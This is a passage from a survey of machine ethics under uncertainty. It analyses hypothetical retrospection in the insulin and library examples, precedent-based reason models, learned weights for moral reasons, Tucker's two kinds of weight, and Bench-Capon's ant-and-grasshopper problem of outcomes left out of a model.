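Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, have a different reason for programming it, which is that a machine can then justify its choices with arguments. Each possible outcome yields one argument, which states that it was acceptable to perform the action, with this result and this probability. Two critical questions determine whether an argument from outcome h′ of action a′ attacks an argument from outcome h of action a:

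1. Did h violate a moral principle that h′ did not?
2. Was a more likely than a′ to violate that principle?

There is an attack only if both answers are yes. The second question preserves Hansson's point about knowledge, because if the outcome is bad, the person can reply that the alternative was no less likely to break the principle. For a utilitarian theory, the questions are whether h had lower utility than h′ and whether a had lower expected utility than a′.

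An action's score, which the researchers later called its non-acceptability, is the total probability of the outcomes whose arguments are attacked. The procedure chooses the action with the lowest score. An action that scores 0 passes Hansson's basic rule. If no action scores 0, the procedure departs from his advice, because it minimises the probability of an indefensible outcome, while he minimises how indefensible the worst outcome is. For example, the procedure would choose an action with a 1 per cent chance of an appalling, inexcusable result over one with a 50 per cent chance of a slightly unacceptable result, whereas Hansson's advice favours the second action.

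Kolker and colleagues also want to avoid putting everything on one scale. They borrow Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss can still defend choosing it, since a holiday is worth far more than an apple, but it is hard to say how many apples a holiday is worth. The program therefore sorts utilities into classes, and any amount in a higher class outweighs any amount in a lower one. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that this goes too far when probabilities are small, because it would justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a remote chance of the holiday.

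All the arguments start from the same list of outcomes and probabilities. Unlike Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme, this one leaves out disputes about facts, so nobody can use it to challenge the claim that Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying within the hour. The program does accept rough estimates in words, such as "probable", which it treats as 75 per cent, give or take 12.

### The library test

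The 2023 paper's test case is an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library's records show that all the other students have borrowed the same book. The system can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data, or ignore it.

Kolker and colleagues assume a 60 per cent chance that the student will read the book if the system recommends it. The student has a 70 per cent chance of passing after reading the book and 30 per cent otherwise, so a recommendation gives a 54 per cent chance of passing (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). It also creates a 5 per cent chance that the other students will find out that their data was used. The table shows the resulting scores in the five settings they tried.

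| What counts | Score for recommending | Score for ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0 | 0.7 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.487 | 0 | Ignore |
| Discovery is in a higher class than passing | 0.487 | 0 | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and there is a ban on misusing data | 1 | 0.7 | Ignore |

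In the first setting, ignoring the book scores 0.7 because the student fails with probability 0.7, and a recommendation could have led to a pass and would have made one more likely. In the third, the expected utility of recommending the book falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for ignoring it. Recommending is then attacked instead, in every outcome except the one where the student passes and nobody finds out.

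The scores don't show how close the decision was. If the loss from discovery were 4.7 instead of 5, recommending would score 0 again and ignoring would score 0.7. The probabilities are also invented, so the test confirms that the program follows its rules, but not that students or librarians would find its arguments convincing.

### Hal's two policies

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the procedure from single actions to policies. It also lets the people responsible for a system rank moral theories, with ties allowed. An attack based on one theory has no effect if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack.

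Hal can take the insulin at once (expected utility −5) or wait the full two hours (−8.4). If he waits, he may die in the first hour, die in the second, or survive. If he takes the insulin, the best outcome is that both people live. The argument from that outcome attacks the arguments from both of Hal's possible deaths while waiting, because each death is a worse result and waiting had the lower expected utility. Waiting therefore scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84. No argument for waiting can attack taking the insulin, even if taking it ends with both people dead, because taking it had the higher expected utility.

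Now add the absolute ban on stealing, which only waiting respects.

| Theories | Score for taking | Score for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility alone | 0 | 0.84 | Take |
| Utility and the ban, ranked equally | 1 | 0.84 | Wait |
| Utility ranked first | 0 | 0.84 | Take |
| The ban ranked first | 1 | 0 | Wait |

The second row ranks the ban equally with utility, but in a choice like this, that has almost the same effect as ranking an absolute ban first. Taking the insulin is certain to break the ban, so it scores 1 whatever good it does. Waiting scores less than 1 as long as Hal has any chance of surviving without the insulin. If that chance were one in a million, waiting would score 0.999999 and the procedure would still select waiting.

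The published formula for the score is different from the one used here:

N(π) = Σ P(h) × |X(h)|

Here P(h) is the probability of outcome h of policy π, and |X(h)| is the number of attacks on its argument. With the ban in place, each of the three outcomes of waiting attacks each of the four outcomes of taking, so the formula gives taking a score of 3, but the paper's diagram gives it 1. The paper's prose describes the score as the probability, for each moral theory, of reaching an outcome open to criticism. The calculations here follow the prose and the diagram. For each theory, they add up the probabilities of the outcomes attacked under that theory, counting each outcome once however many attackers it has, and then add the totals for the theories.

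Counting attackers would make the result depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Suppose the modeller splits "both live" into four versions, each with probability 0.15, according to where Carla finds replacement insulin. Each version attacks both outcomes in which Hal dies, so waiting now scores 4 × 0.84 = 3.36. Taking still scores 3, so Hal should take the insulin, although the risks to both people are the same as before. The program merges outcomes that are equally good under every theory, which would prevent this change, but a trivial difference in value between the four versions would stop it from merging them. If the score adds probabilities instead, the split makes no difference.

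### Is this just expected utility?

When utilitarianism is the only theory, the 2025 procedure selects exactly the policies with the highest expected utility. To prove this, suppose there are finitely many policies, each with finitely many outcomes that all have positive probability. Let u(h) be the utility of outcome h and EU(π) the expected utility of policy π.

- Suppose π has the highest expected utility. No other policy has a higher one, so the answer to the second critical question is always no. Nothing attacks π, and it scores 0.
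- Suppose π does not have the highest expected utility. Then some policy π* has EU(π*) > EU(π). The best outcome of π* is at least as good as its average, and the worst outcome of π is no better than its average. So max u(h*) ≥ EU(π*) > EU(π) ≥ min u(h), where h* ranges over the outcomes of π* and h over those of π. The argument from the best outcome of π* therefore attacks the argument from the worst outcome of π. That outcome has positive probability, so π scores more than 0.

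At least one policy has the highest expected utility, so the lowest score is 0, and only such policies achieve it. The proof works for either version of the score, and for single actions as well as policies.

It doesn't work for the 2023 program, which also allows an attack when two actions have equal expected utility. Suppose action A always gives −5, action B gives 0 or −10 with equal probability, and action C gives 0 with probability 0.6 and −12.75 with probability 0.4. The expected utilities are −5, −5 and −5.1. A and B attack each other, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. C wins with the lowest score, 0.4, although it also has the lowest expected utility. The 2025 version is better because it requires a strict difference in expected utility.

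So if Hal is a utilitarian, looking back gives him no new advice, and the objections to expected utility still apply in full. It does give him a useful way to explain his choice. If Carla dies and someone complains that she would have lived if he had waited, he can answer that waiting was the worse prospect for the two of them together. But he could have got the same answer from the expected utilities.

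The procedure is more useful when there are several theories, because they don't need a common scale. One can assign numbers while another only classifies actions by whether they broke a rule. The modeller can also treat each person's welfare as a separate theory, which shows who bears the risk. If Hal's life and Carla's life are separate theories of equal rank, taking the insulin scores 0.25, because Carla dies with that probability and waiting would have been safer for her. Waiting scores 0.84. Hal should still take the insulin, but the 0.25 reflects Carla's complaint, whereas taking it scored 0 when their utilities were added together.

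This advantage comes with a serious drawback, because the score measures how often an action gives grounds for complaint under a theory, not how bad the violation is. Suppose Hal has to break Carla's window to get in, and the modeller counts this as a tiny loss to her. Every outcome of taking the insulin is now slightly worse for Carla than waiting would have been, so taking scores 1 and waiting still scores 0.84. By this measure Hal should wait, even though he will probably die, to avoid breaking a window. Hansson's procedure avoids this result because it takes into account how serious each violation is. A modeller could ignore small losses, but deciding which losses are small enough would mean comparing one person's loss with another's after all.

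### Planning with a budget

A machine usually has an ordinary goal as well as moral limits. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives each step a cost and sets a budget, the highest expected cost the agent may incur on the way to its goal. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest score among those within the budget, and breaks ties by lowest expected cost.

The budget is meant to stop an agent from doing good forever. In the paper's example, a program that manages a company's investments could keep giving to charity until the company goes bankrupt. Because a policy can depend on the time as well as the state, the program can give for a while and then return to its goal.

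The planning algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the initial state, with a rough estimate of how well each later state will turn out under each theory.
2. Working back from later times to earlier ones, calculate what each action can be expected to achieve under each theory, and what it will cost.
3. Discard combinations of results that exceed the budget. Also discard any combination that another matches on every measure and beats on at least one.
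4. Add the states that the remaining actions can lead to, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no promising states left to add and the estimates have settled.
5. Extract the remaining policies and list the possible outcomes of each, with their probabilities.
6. Compare the arguments from these outcomes, and choose a policy with the lowest score.

Steps 1 to 4 save work because the planner never has to examine states that only poor policies would reach. The last two steps can still be slow because the planner compares the outcomes of every remaining policy with those of every other, and the number of outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a policy. The researchers recommend the algorithm for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

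### The insulin experiment

To test the planner, the researchers built a larger version of Hal's dilemma. An insulin delivery is due in 200 minutes, and Hal makes a decision every ten minutes. Without insulin, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step. He can wait or go to Carla's house, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught and having to wait under arrest. Once inside, he searches for the insulin and may leave money. A large sum has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost, and a small sum has a 10 per cent chance. When he finds the insulin, he can take it or go home. Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step without it, and Hal replaces it after the delivery.

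The problem has 286 combinations of state and time. The researchers ran seven configurations five times each on a laptop and averaged the running times.

| What counts | Chosen policy | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Score | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lives equally | Take | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla's life first, then Hal's | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 | 44.7 |
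| Hal's life first, then Carla's | Take | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 | 44.0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, equally | Take | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal's life and a ban on stealing without compensation, then Carla's life | Take and leave the large sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 | 57.7 |
| Carla's life, with a budget | Best for Carla within the budget | Not counted | −0.77 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Carla's life and a ban on stealing, with a budget | Best for Carla within the budget | Not counted | −0.77 | 0 | 58.0 |

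The planner is fast at this size, and its choices change with the ranking as they should. But the dilemma is easier than the two-hour version because Hal's chance of surviving all twenty steps without insulin is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The case for taking insulin is therefore overwhelming unless Carla's safety has absolute priority.

Under the researchers' own rule, the attacks that raise the score above 0 in the first configuration must come from the risk to Carla. The researchers suggest instead that the score is above 0 because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. But the same policy is chosen when Hal's life ranks first, so it is the best available for him, and no argument based on his life can attack it.

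The other scores support this. Hal reaches the insulin if he survives two steps and avoids arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. The chance that he does so and Carla then dies within the next 18 steps is about 0.109, the score in the first row. Adding 0.128 for the theft gives 0.237, the score in the fourth row. With the large payment, the theft remains uncompensated 30 per cent of the time, which adds only 0.038 to the 0.109 and gives 0.147. This score includes the risk to Carla, which should not have affected it because her life is supposed to rank below Hal's in that configuration. The planner probably ranked all three theories equally.

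An equally ranked ban on stealing kept Hal at home in the two-policy case, but it doesn't with these figures. He usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything, so the ban adds little to the score. This makes an attempted theft look more acceptable the less likely it is to succeed, which is hard to justify if the ban is meant to apply to Hal's decision and not just to its outcome.

In the version with a budget, Hal's goal is to have insulin, each step costs 1, and the budget is 18.5. The chosen policy has an expected cost of about 18.39, so it uses almost all of the budget to reduce the risk to Carla. Waiting throughout never reaches the goal, and the planner discards it for exceeding the budget before comparing any arguments. In the last configuration, waiting is the only policy that is sure to respect the ban on stealing. The policy that remains involves theft but still scores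 0, because no better policy is left to attack it. Readers should therefore check what the budget has ruled out before taking a score of 0 as moral approval.

### Looking back only from the end

Hansson allows a person to look back from any time in a branch. The planner looks back only from the end, an assumption its designers acknowledge. Earlier events still count because the planner adds up utilities over the whole sequence and records whether Hal has stolen anything. But a later benefit can cancel an earlier harm. In the 2023 paper, Kolker and colleagues ask whether an agent that makes someone unhappy and later compensates them may ignore the unhappiness. They leave the question open.

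Suppose Hal takes Carla's insulin and both of them live. Nobody has died in that outcome, so looking back from it gives no argument against his action based on either person's life. But an hour earlier, Carla was without insulin and didn't know whether she would survive. She could reasonably object that Hal put her life at risk without asking, and that objection is equally good whether she lives or dies.

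A modeller could try to include this objection by treating "Hal endangered Carla" as a separate violation. But taking the insulin always endangers her, so it would score 1 and Hal would have to wait, as he did under the equally ranked ban on stealing. The procedure would need a measure of how serious each violation is, like Hansson's f(a, v), to give Carla's complaint some weight without letting it alone decide what Hal should do.

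## Can precedents and weighted reasons cover uncertain outcomes?

To weigh Carla's complaint against Hal's death, somebody has to judge how serious each is. Courts do this by looking at past decisions, which show what earlier judges thought more important, and rarely use numbers. Some researchers use such decisions to rank reasons, and others use them to estimate numerical weights.

### A ranking built from past decisions

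John Horty, whose dominance rule appeared earlier, also devised the reason model of precedent. In this model, a judge decides a case for a reason, which consists of one or more factors that favour the winning side. The decision ranks that reason above all the factors on the losing side. A later judge may decide either way, as long as the decision doesn't contradict an existing ranking.

Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, illustrates this with a dog shelter that has decided two applications to adopt a dog.

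| Applicant | Factors in favour | Factors against | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ursula | Has owned a pet, sufficient income | Small flat | Accepted | Has owned a pet |
| Victor | Has owned a pet, sufficient income | Works shifts | Rejected | Works shifts |

The decision about Ursula ranks experience with pets above a small flat. The decision about Victor ranks shift work above experience with pets, above a sufficient income, and above the two combined.

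William has owned a pet, works shifts and lives in a small flat. To accept him, the shelter would have to rank his experience above his shift work. That would contradict the decision about Victor, so the shelter must reject him. Tara's situation is the same except that her spouse lives with her, which is a new factor in her favour. No past decision ranks shift work above experience with pets combined with a spouse at home, so the shelter may accept her. It may also reject her because of her shifts.

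The reason for a decision can matter more than the full list of facts. Suppose an applicant has owned a pet and lives in a small flat, but the form has no information about income. This application is weaker than Ursula's, but the shelter must still accept it because its only reason for accepting Ursula was her experience.

The rankings concern facts that the judge knows when deciding, so an uncertain result can enter the model only as a present fact, such as "taking the insulin puts its owner's life at risk". For example, an ethics committee might once have allowed a man to take a neighbour's insulin because he would otherwise have died, although this gave the neighbour a 1 per cent risk of death. If taking Carla's insulin gives her a 90 per cent risk, the same factors are present, and the committee must allow Hal to take it unless it can find a new factor. Factors that are only present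 or absent are too crude to represent the size of a risk.

### Risks that come in degrees

In artificial intelligence and law, a dimension is a feature with an ordered range of values, such as a person's income, together with the side that higher values favour. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes how a dimension gives rise to a factor at a switching point. A company that tells a few outsiders its trade secret may not harm its case, but at some point the number of disclosures becomes a factor for the defendant. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), Adam Rigoni proposed that precedents show where the switching points are.

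A modeller could treat the probability of harm as another dimension. The examples in these works involve things like income and disclosures, so the following case is only an illustration. Suppose a court accepts a 5 per cent risk of an injury. Later courts must then accept a 2 per cent risk of the same injury on otherwise identical facts. If another court rejects a 20 per cent risk, later courts must also reject a 30 per cent risk. They can decide either way on risks between 5 and 20 per cent until a new decision narrows the gap.

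This method needs only the order of the risks, which is an advantage in court. A judge may know that a new machine is safer than an old one without being able to put a figure on the danger from either.

A court may also say how far its reason extends, but in Horty's first version with dimensions, such a limit did not bind later courts. If the court that accepted the 5 per cent risk added that anything below 10 per cent would have been acceptable, a later court could still treat an increase from 5 to 8 per cent as a new reason to refuse, even though the stated limit seems to settle the case. Horty later revised the model to prevent this.

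Courts sometimes contradict one another. Thölke describes a solution by Ilaria Canavotto that allows a new decision to repeat an existing contradiction but not to add another. Suppose one court has accepted a 5 per cent risk and another has rejected a 3 per cent risk on the same facts. A third court considering a 4 per cent risk will follow one precedent and contradict the other whatever it decides, so by Canavotto's reasoning it may decide either way.

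### When the size of the harm changes as well

A new case can be compared with a precedent only if it is at least as good, or at least as bad, on every dimension. Suppose a court has accepted a 5 per cent risk of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 50.

| New risk | Expected loss | What the precedent requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing 1,000 | 20 | Accept it |
| 2% chance of losing 1,100 | 22 | Nothing |
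| 2% chance of losing 100,000 | 2,000 | Nothing |

The model treats the last two risks alike because each is less likely than the risk the court accepted but involves a larger loss. Yet compared with the accepted risk, one has less than half the expected loss and the other has forty times as much.

Trade secrets law has a similar problem. A competitor who uses a stolen secret may save time, money or both, and *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* derives a single factor from these two dimensions. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* recommends settling such trade-offs when deciding which factors apply, so that the factors are independent when weighed. Probability and loss could likewise produce one factor, "serious risk". If this factor applied only when the expected loss exceeded 50, a court would have to accept the 2 per cent chance of losing 1,100, because the expected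 loss is only 22.

Courts could also use precedents to set the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risks. Accepting a risk would commit them to accepting any other whose probability and loss are both no higher, and rejecting a risk would commit them to rejecting any other whose probability and loss are both no lower. On a graph of probability against loss, the boundary would gradually take the shape of a staircase. An advantage over using expected value is that courts could treat two risks differently even if their expected losses were equal. For example, a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.05 per cent chance of losing 100,000 both have an expected loss of 50, but a court could accept the first and reject the second because the larger loss might ruin somebody.

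The staircase needs many decisions, and each added dimension makes fewer cases comparable. A court that also considered the quality of the evidence, which Alexy's reliability factor measures, would have three dimensions. Hal's case has at least two, his risk of death if he waits and Carla's if he takes the insulin. A precedent that allowed the taking when these risks were 84 and 25 per cent would settle a case with risks of 90 and 10 per cent, but not one with risks of 95 and 26 per cent. Precedents are therefore better suited to risks that recur in similar form, such as the side effects of medicines, than to unusual dilemmas.

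### An agent that learns reasons from a judge

Lisa Dargasz built Horty's account of reasons into a reinforcement learning agent in her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent has to deliver a package across a river in a simulated world, using a narrow bridge. People walk about and sometimes fall into the water, where they soon drown unless the agent rescues them. If the agent collides with somebody on the bridge, it may push them in.

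The architecture adds three things to ordinary reinforcement learning:

- **A reasoning unit** contains default rules, which link a fact to an obligation and allow exceptions. If someone is in the water, the agent should rescue them. If someone is on the bridge, the agent should not push them off. A priority order settles conflicts between the rules.
- **Separate modules** make the agent's behaviour fit its obligations. For a prohibition, a designer can use a shield that blocks forbidden moves. For a rescue, a designer can train a neural network to carry it out.
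- **A moral judge**, such as a group of people with a stake in the system, gives feedback on particular cases. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the agent adds the rule. The judge can correct the priorities in the same way.

In the first experiments, the agent learned reasons from feedback and acted on the resulting obligations. Dargasz also compared it with an agent that learned from separate rewards for moral and practical success. She sees the comparison as further support for her approach, although the tests revealed limitations in the architecture and its implementation. The judge in these experiments was a rule-based program, so the tests show that the agent can learn rules that somebody has already written down. This is easier than learning from people who are unsure or disagree.

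In this system, only the environment is uncertain. The agent can't predict who will fall in the water or whether a collision will push someone off the bridge. But the reason "someone is in the water" is either true or false, and it creates the same obligation whether a rescue has a 95 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of success. If rescuing people ranks above not pushing them, these rules require the agent to push somebody off the bridge even for a rescue that will almost certainly fail.

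Dargasz discusses the possible objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggests that future work could use expected outcomes to help rank reasons. A simpler repair would add the fact "a rescue is likely to succeed" to the rule. The agent would then have to estimate the chance of success, and the judge would have to decide where "likely" begins, which raises the problem of switching points again.

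### Learning duties and weights from judged cases

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot recognises ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. It chooses from six actions, such as reminding the patient or notifying a supervisor, and has seven duties, such as preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. In each situation, every action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

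The robot ranks its actions by a principle that a program called GenEth learns from ethicists, who say which of two actions is better in particular cases. The principle consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference between the two actions for every duty. One action is better than another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth starts with the lowest possible minimums and raises them until the principle supports every choice the ethicists approved and none that they rejected.

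Suppose action A scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, while action B scores −1 and 2. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives differences of 2 and −3. If the ethicists prefer A, one possible clause requires a difference of at least 2 for preventing harm and at least −3 for autonomy. This clause works like a precedent with two dimensions, since it also covers every pair of actions whose differences are at least as large. But GenEth raises a minimum only when the judged cases require it, so its clauses often extend well beyond those cases. GenEth may therefore give a definite answer that no ethicist has considered where precedents would leave a judge free to decide.

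Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, give each reason a numerical weight. They add up the weights of the reasons for an option, subtract the weights of those against it, and allow any option if no other has a higher total. Further facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason.

In their example, you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your hungry niece. Her hunger adds 3 in favor of giving it to her, and her pleasure adds 2. She stole a toy, which would subtract 3, but because she regrets it, it subtracts only 1. Giving her the cake therefore totals 4. Your pleasure adds 2 in favor of eating it. You also promised your mother you would eat it, which would add another 2, but she has released you from that promise. Your niece should therefore get the cake, although the two options would tie if the promise still held.

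Alcaraz and colleagues learn the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with ten sets of weights and scores each by how many judged cases it gets right. It then keeps the better sets, combines parts of them and makes random changes, repeating this for 100 rounds. The researchers generated artificial cases, used 200 for training and tested the results on 300 others.

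With 50 reasons and other considerations, the learned weights gave the right answer in 90 to 95 per cent of the test cases, depending on the formula for combining them. With 100, they were right in more than 80 per cent. Equal weights, which required no learning, were right in 62 to 73 per cent, so most of the success came from knowing which facts supported or opposed which options. The correct answers also came from the same kind of formula that the learner used. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover hidden weights, but not that people's moral judgements follow such weights.

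Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent on average even when the researchers gave each training case a 40 per cent chance of having its answer replaced at random. This is encouraging, but people's mistakes about risk may not cancel out as random mistakes tend to. If the judges consistently ignored small risks, the algorithm would learn to ignore them too.

Neither system learns to account for probability. The robot's decision tree gives each action one fixed set of scores in each situation, although a patient who misses a dose may or may not come to harm. Alcaraz and colleagues note that GenEth's designers mention probability as a "meta-feature" and suggest keeping it out of the representation.

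Suppose ethicists respect a patient's refusal when the risk of harm is 1 per cent but override it when the risk is 50 per cent, even though the two cases have the same scores. These judgements would produce a contradiction in GenEth. Its users resolve contradictions by adding duties or finer degrees, so they would probably notice that the scores leave out the probability of harm. The genetic algorithm would treat one of the judgements as an error. Its tolerance of bad data is useful, but here it would hide a real difference between the cases.

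### Reasons that justify and reasons that require

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, give each reason two weights, following the philosopher Chris Tucker. Justifying weight measures how strongly a reason helps to make an option permissible. Requiring weight measures how strongly it helps to make the alternatives impermissible. Option a is acceptable in comparison with option b if

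J(a, b) ≥ R(b, a)

Here J(a, b) is the total justifying weight of the reasons for a over b, and R(b, a) is the total requiring weight of the reasons for b over a. An option is permissible if it passes this test against every alternative.

In one of Tucker's examples, a child is trapped in a burning building. A passer-by can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. Both weights are 100 for saving the child and 25 for keeping the promise.

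- Going to the café is permissible, since 500 + 25 is more than 100.
- Saving the child is permissible, since 100 is more than 25.
- Watching is impermissible, since it has no justification to set against the 25 for keeping the promise.

If each reason had only one weight, the 500 for avoiding the burns would outweigh the 100 for saving the child, making the rescue wrong. Using two weights allows for heroism, because avoiding the burns excuses the passer-by from the rescue without forbidding it.

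Yu and colleagues apply the model to a judge who must decide where a child will live after a divorce. The child has a stronger bond with the father, and the mother lives in a better school district. If a parent also asks for shared custody, the parents' ability to cooperate becomes a reason to grant it. The weights are illustrative and don't come from a real case.

| Comparison | Reason | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
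|---|---|---|---|
| Father over mother | Bond | 7 | 3 |
| Mother over father | School | 6 | 2 |
| Father over shared custody | Bond | 5 | 3 |
| Mother over shared custody | School | 5 | 2 |
| Shared custody over either parent | Cooperation | 1 | 4 |

If the two parents are the only options, both are permissible, because 7 is more than 2 and 6 is more than 3. Adding shared custody doesn't change this, because each parent's justifying weight of 5 is more than the 4 for cooperation. Shared custody is impermissible, since its justifying weight of 1 is less than the father's 3 and the mother's 2. To choose between the parents, Yu and colleagues compare the margins. The father's is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so he gets custody.

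If the requiring weight of cooperation were 6 instead of 4, no option would be permissible. Sole custody would fail because each parent's weight of 5 is less than 6 (a requiring weight of exactly 5 would still permit it), and shared custody would fail as before. Cooperation would be important enough to rule out sole custody, but not enough to justify sharing. This might fairly describe a hard case, but the judge would still have to make an order.

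Yu and colleagues prove that at least one option is always permissible if each option's reasons and their weights stay the same whatever the alternative, and if every reason has more justifying than requiring weight. The option with the highest total requiring weight is then permissible, because its total justifying weight is even higher and so exceeds the requiring weight of every alternative. The reason for shared custody doesn't meet the second condition, because its justifying weight is 1 and its requiring weight is 4.

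### Can a weight include a probability?

The custody weights don't include probabilities, although the judge can only predict whether the parents will cooperate. An obvious remedy is to multiply each reason's weight by the probability of the result it concerns.

This gives a sensible answer for Hal. Suppose each life has a weight of 10, and Hal's own life can justify an action but not require it, because he is free to sacrifice himself. On the earlier figures, taking the insulin at once lowers his risk of death from 84 to 25 per cent and raises Carla's from 0 to 25 per cent. His reason for taking it has a justifying weight of 10 × 0.59 = 5.9. His reason for leaving it has a justifying weight and a requiring weight of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 each. He may take the insulin because 5.9 is more than 2.5, and he may leave it because nothing requires him to save himself. Maximising expected utility would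 oblige him to take it. Under the weighted reasons, taking it becomes impermissible only if Carla's risk is above 59 per cent, the same threshold as when he compared expected deaths.

The remedy works less well with weights that were chosen on the assumption that outcomes are certain. If the passer-by has only a 20 per cent chance of saving the child, both weights for the rescue fall from 100 to 20. This is less than the 25 for the promise to meet a friend at a café, so attempting the rescue would count as wrong. As with Alexy's grades, the size of the gap between two weights matters once outcomes are uncertain.

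Learned weights have the same problem. Cases without risk mainly show which reasons outweigh which, and many sets of weights can give the same verdicts. To find weights that still work when multiplied by probabilities, researchers would also need judgements about risky cases, with the risks recorded. Without that record, a weight for "endangers a neighbour" learned mostly from cases with a 5 per cent risk would be far too low for a case with a 50 per cent risk.

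An average can also hide what the decision depends on. Suppose successful cooperation would have a justifying weight of 2 and a requiring weight of 8, and the parents have a 50 per cent chance of achieving it. Multiplying each weight by this probability gives the 1 and 4 in the table, so custody for either parent is permissible. But if the judge knew that the parents would cooperate, the requiring weight of 8 would rule out custody for either parent, and if the judge knew they wouldn't, there would be no reason to share custody. The judge therefore has a good reason to find out more before deciding, which the weight of 4 does not show.

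Such weights are also hard to update when new evidence arrives. If a social worker reports that the parents have started to quarrel, the judge should reduce the weight of cooperation, but can't tell by how much without knowing what probability that weight already included.

It is better to store importance and probability separately and multiply them only when comparing options, much as Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2018 model does. Alcaraz and colleagues' model offers another way to keep them separate, because a low probability could be a fact that weakens a reason. In one of their formulas, a weakening fact of strength 3 divides a reason's weight by 1 + 3, which is the same as multiplying it by a probability of 25 per cent. A parent who opposes shared custody could then challenge the prediction that both parents will cooperate without denying that cooperation would be good for the child.

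## What can be done about options and outcomes that nobody listed?

All the methods described so far compare options and outcomes already in a model. If an important one is missing, better weights or probabilities for the others won't reveal it. Bench-Capon shows how serious this can be with his model of the ant and the grasshopper.

### The grasshopper's gun

When the idle grasshopper asks for food in winter, the ant can share its surplus or feast and let the grasshopper die. Bench-Capon argues that an ant concerned with long-term consequences has good reason to refuse, at least after a first offence, because otherwise nobody would work. But if the grasshopper has a gun, it might shoot the ant for refusing. The diagram has no transition from refusing to the ant's death, so the ant would refuse without considering that outcome.

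The ant makes this mistake whichever standard it uses. If it judges by actual results, it has to predict them, and it predicts a feast from its diagram. If it judges by expected results, it can assign probabilities only to the listed outcomes. If it uses dominance, it compares the two actions in each listed state, and the grasshopper is unarmed in all of them. The refusal does count as wrong when judged by its actual results, but those are known only after the ant is dead.

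Agents that follow rules also depend on the designer's list. The simplest way to make a program obey a rule is to delete the forbidden transitions. Some electronic marketplaces, including a famous early one based on the Barcelona fish market, do this by offering users only legal moves. If a designer deletes playing in summer and giving food away in winter, every ant works and idlers gain nothing, but an ant can't hand over food even when it sees the gun.

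Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, describe a park with bollards that keep vehicles out for visitors' safety. When someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park, the bollards keep the ambulance out too. Legislators know they can't foresee every exception, so they use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leave judges some discretion, whereas deleting a transition leaves none.

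The two approaches do lead to different judgements of the ant afterwards. Its refusal was wrong judged by the consequences, though perhaps excusable, but right judged by the rules, in which case Bench-Capon calls the ant a martyr. He doubts that people would accept this defence from a machine whose designer knew it would follow its rules blindly.

### Arguments from outside the diagram

Bench-Capon's proposal treats virtues as ways of ranking needs. An agent is selfish if it puts its own less basic needs, such as play, above somebody else's more basic ones, such as food, and altruistic if it does the reverse. The agent chooses by comparing arguments under an acceptable ranking. Some of these arguments can come from other agents rather than from its own diagram.

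The grasshopper can therefore tell the ant, "If you refuse, you will die." The ant adds this to its arguments, ranks its life above a feast and hands over the food. The grasshopper has acted unethically, but the ant has not. If the ant thinks the grasshopper is bluffing and refuses, it makes a misjudgement, not a moral error.

This is an improvement, but it works only if somebody speaks up. A grasshopper that shoots without warning would still kill the ant. The grasshopper's claim is also false according to the ant's own diagram, so the ant needs a way to decide when to believe others over the diagram. Bench-Capon accepts that listening to others exposes an agent to lies and threats, and says the agent may need to estimate how trustworthy those others are.

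If the diagram stays the same, the ant also can't reason beyond the sentence it has heard. It can't work out whether an armed grasshopper will return every winter, and its only options are still to give or refuse. Bench-Capon compares this to *The Magnificent Seven*, a film in which bandits rob a village of its harvest each year. The villagers hire gunmen, but no argument about giving or refusing would add that option to the ant's list.

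Outside arguments work better when the missing item is a reason. In another of Bench-Capon's examples, a chess player can force a draw by repeating moves, or play on and lose unless the opponent makes a mistake. The draw looks better until a teammate points out that the team needs a win. The designer had not foreseen team matches, but the model already included every move, so the player can act on the teammate's argument at once.

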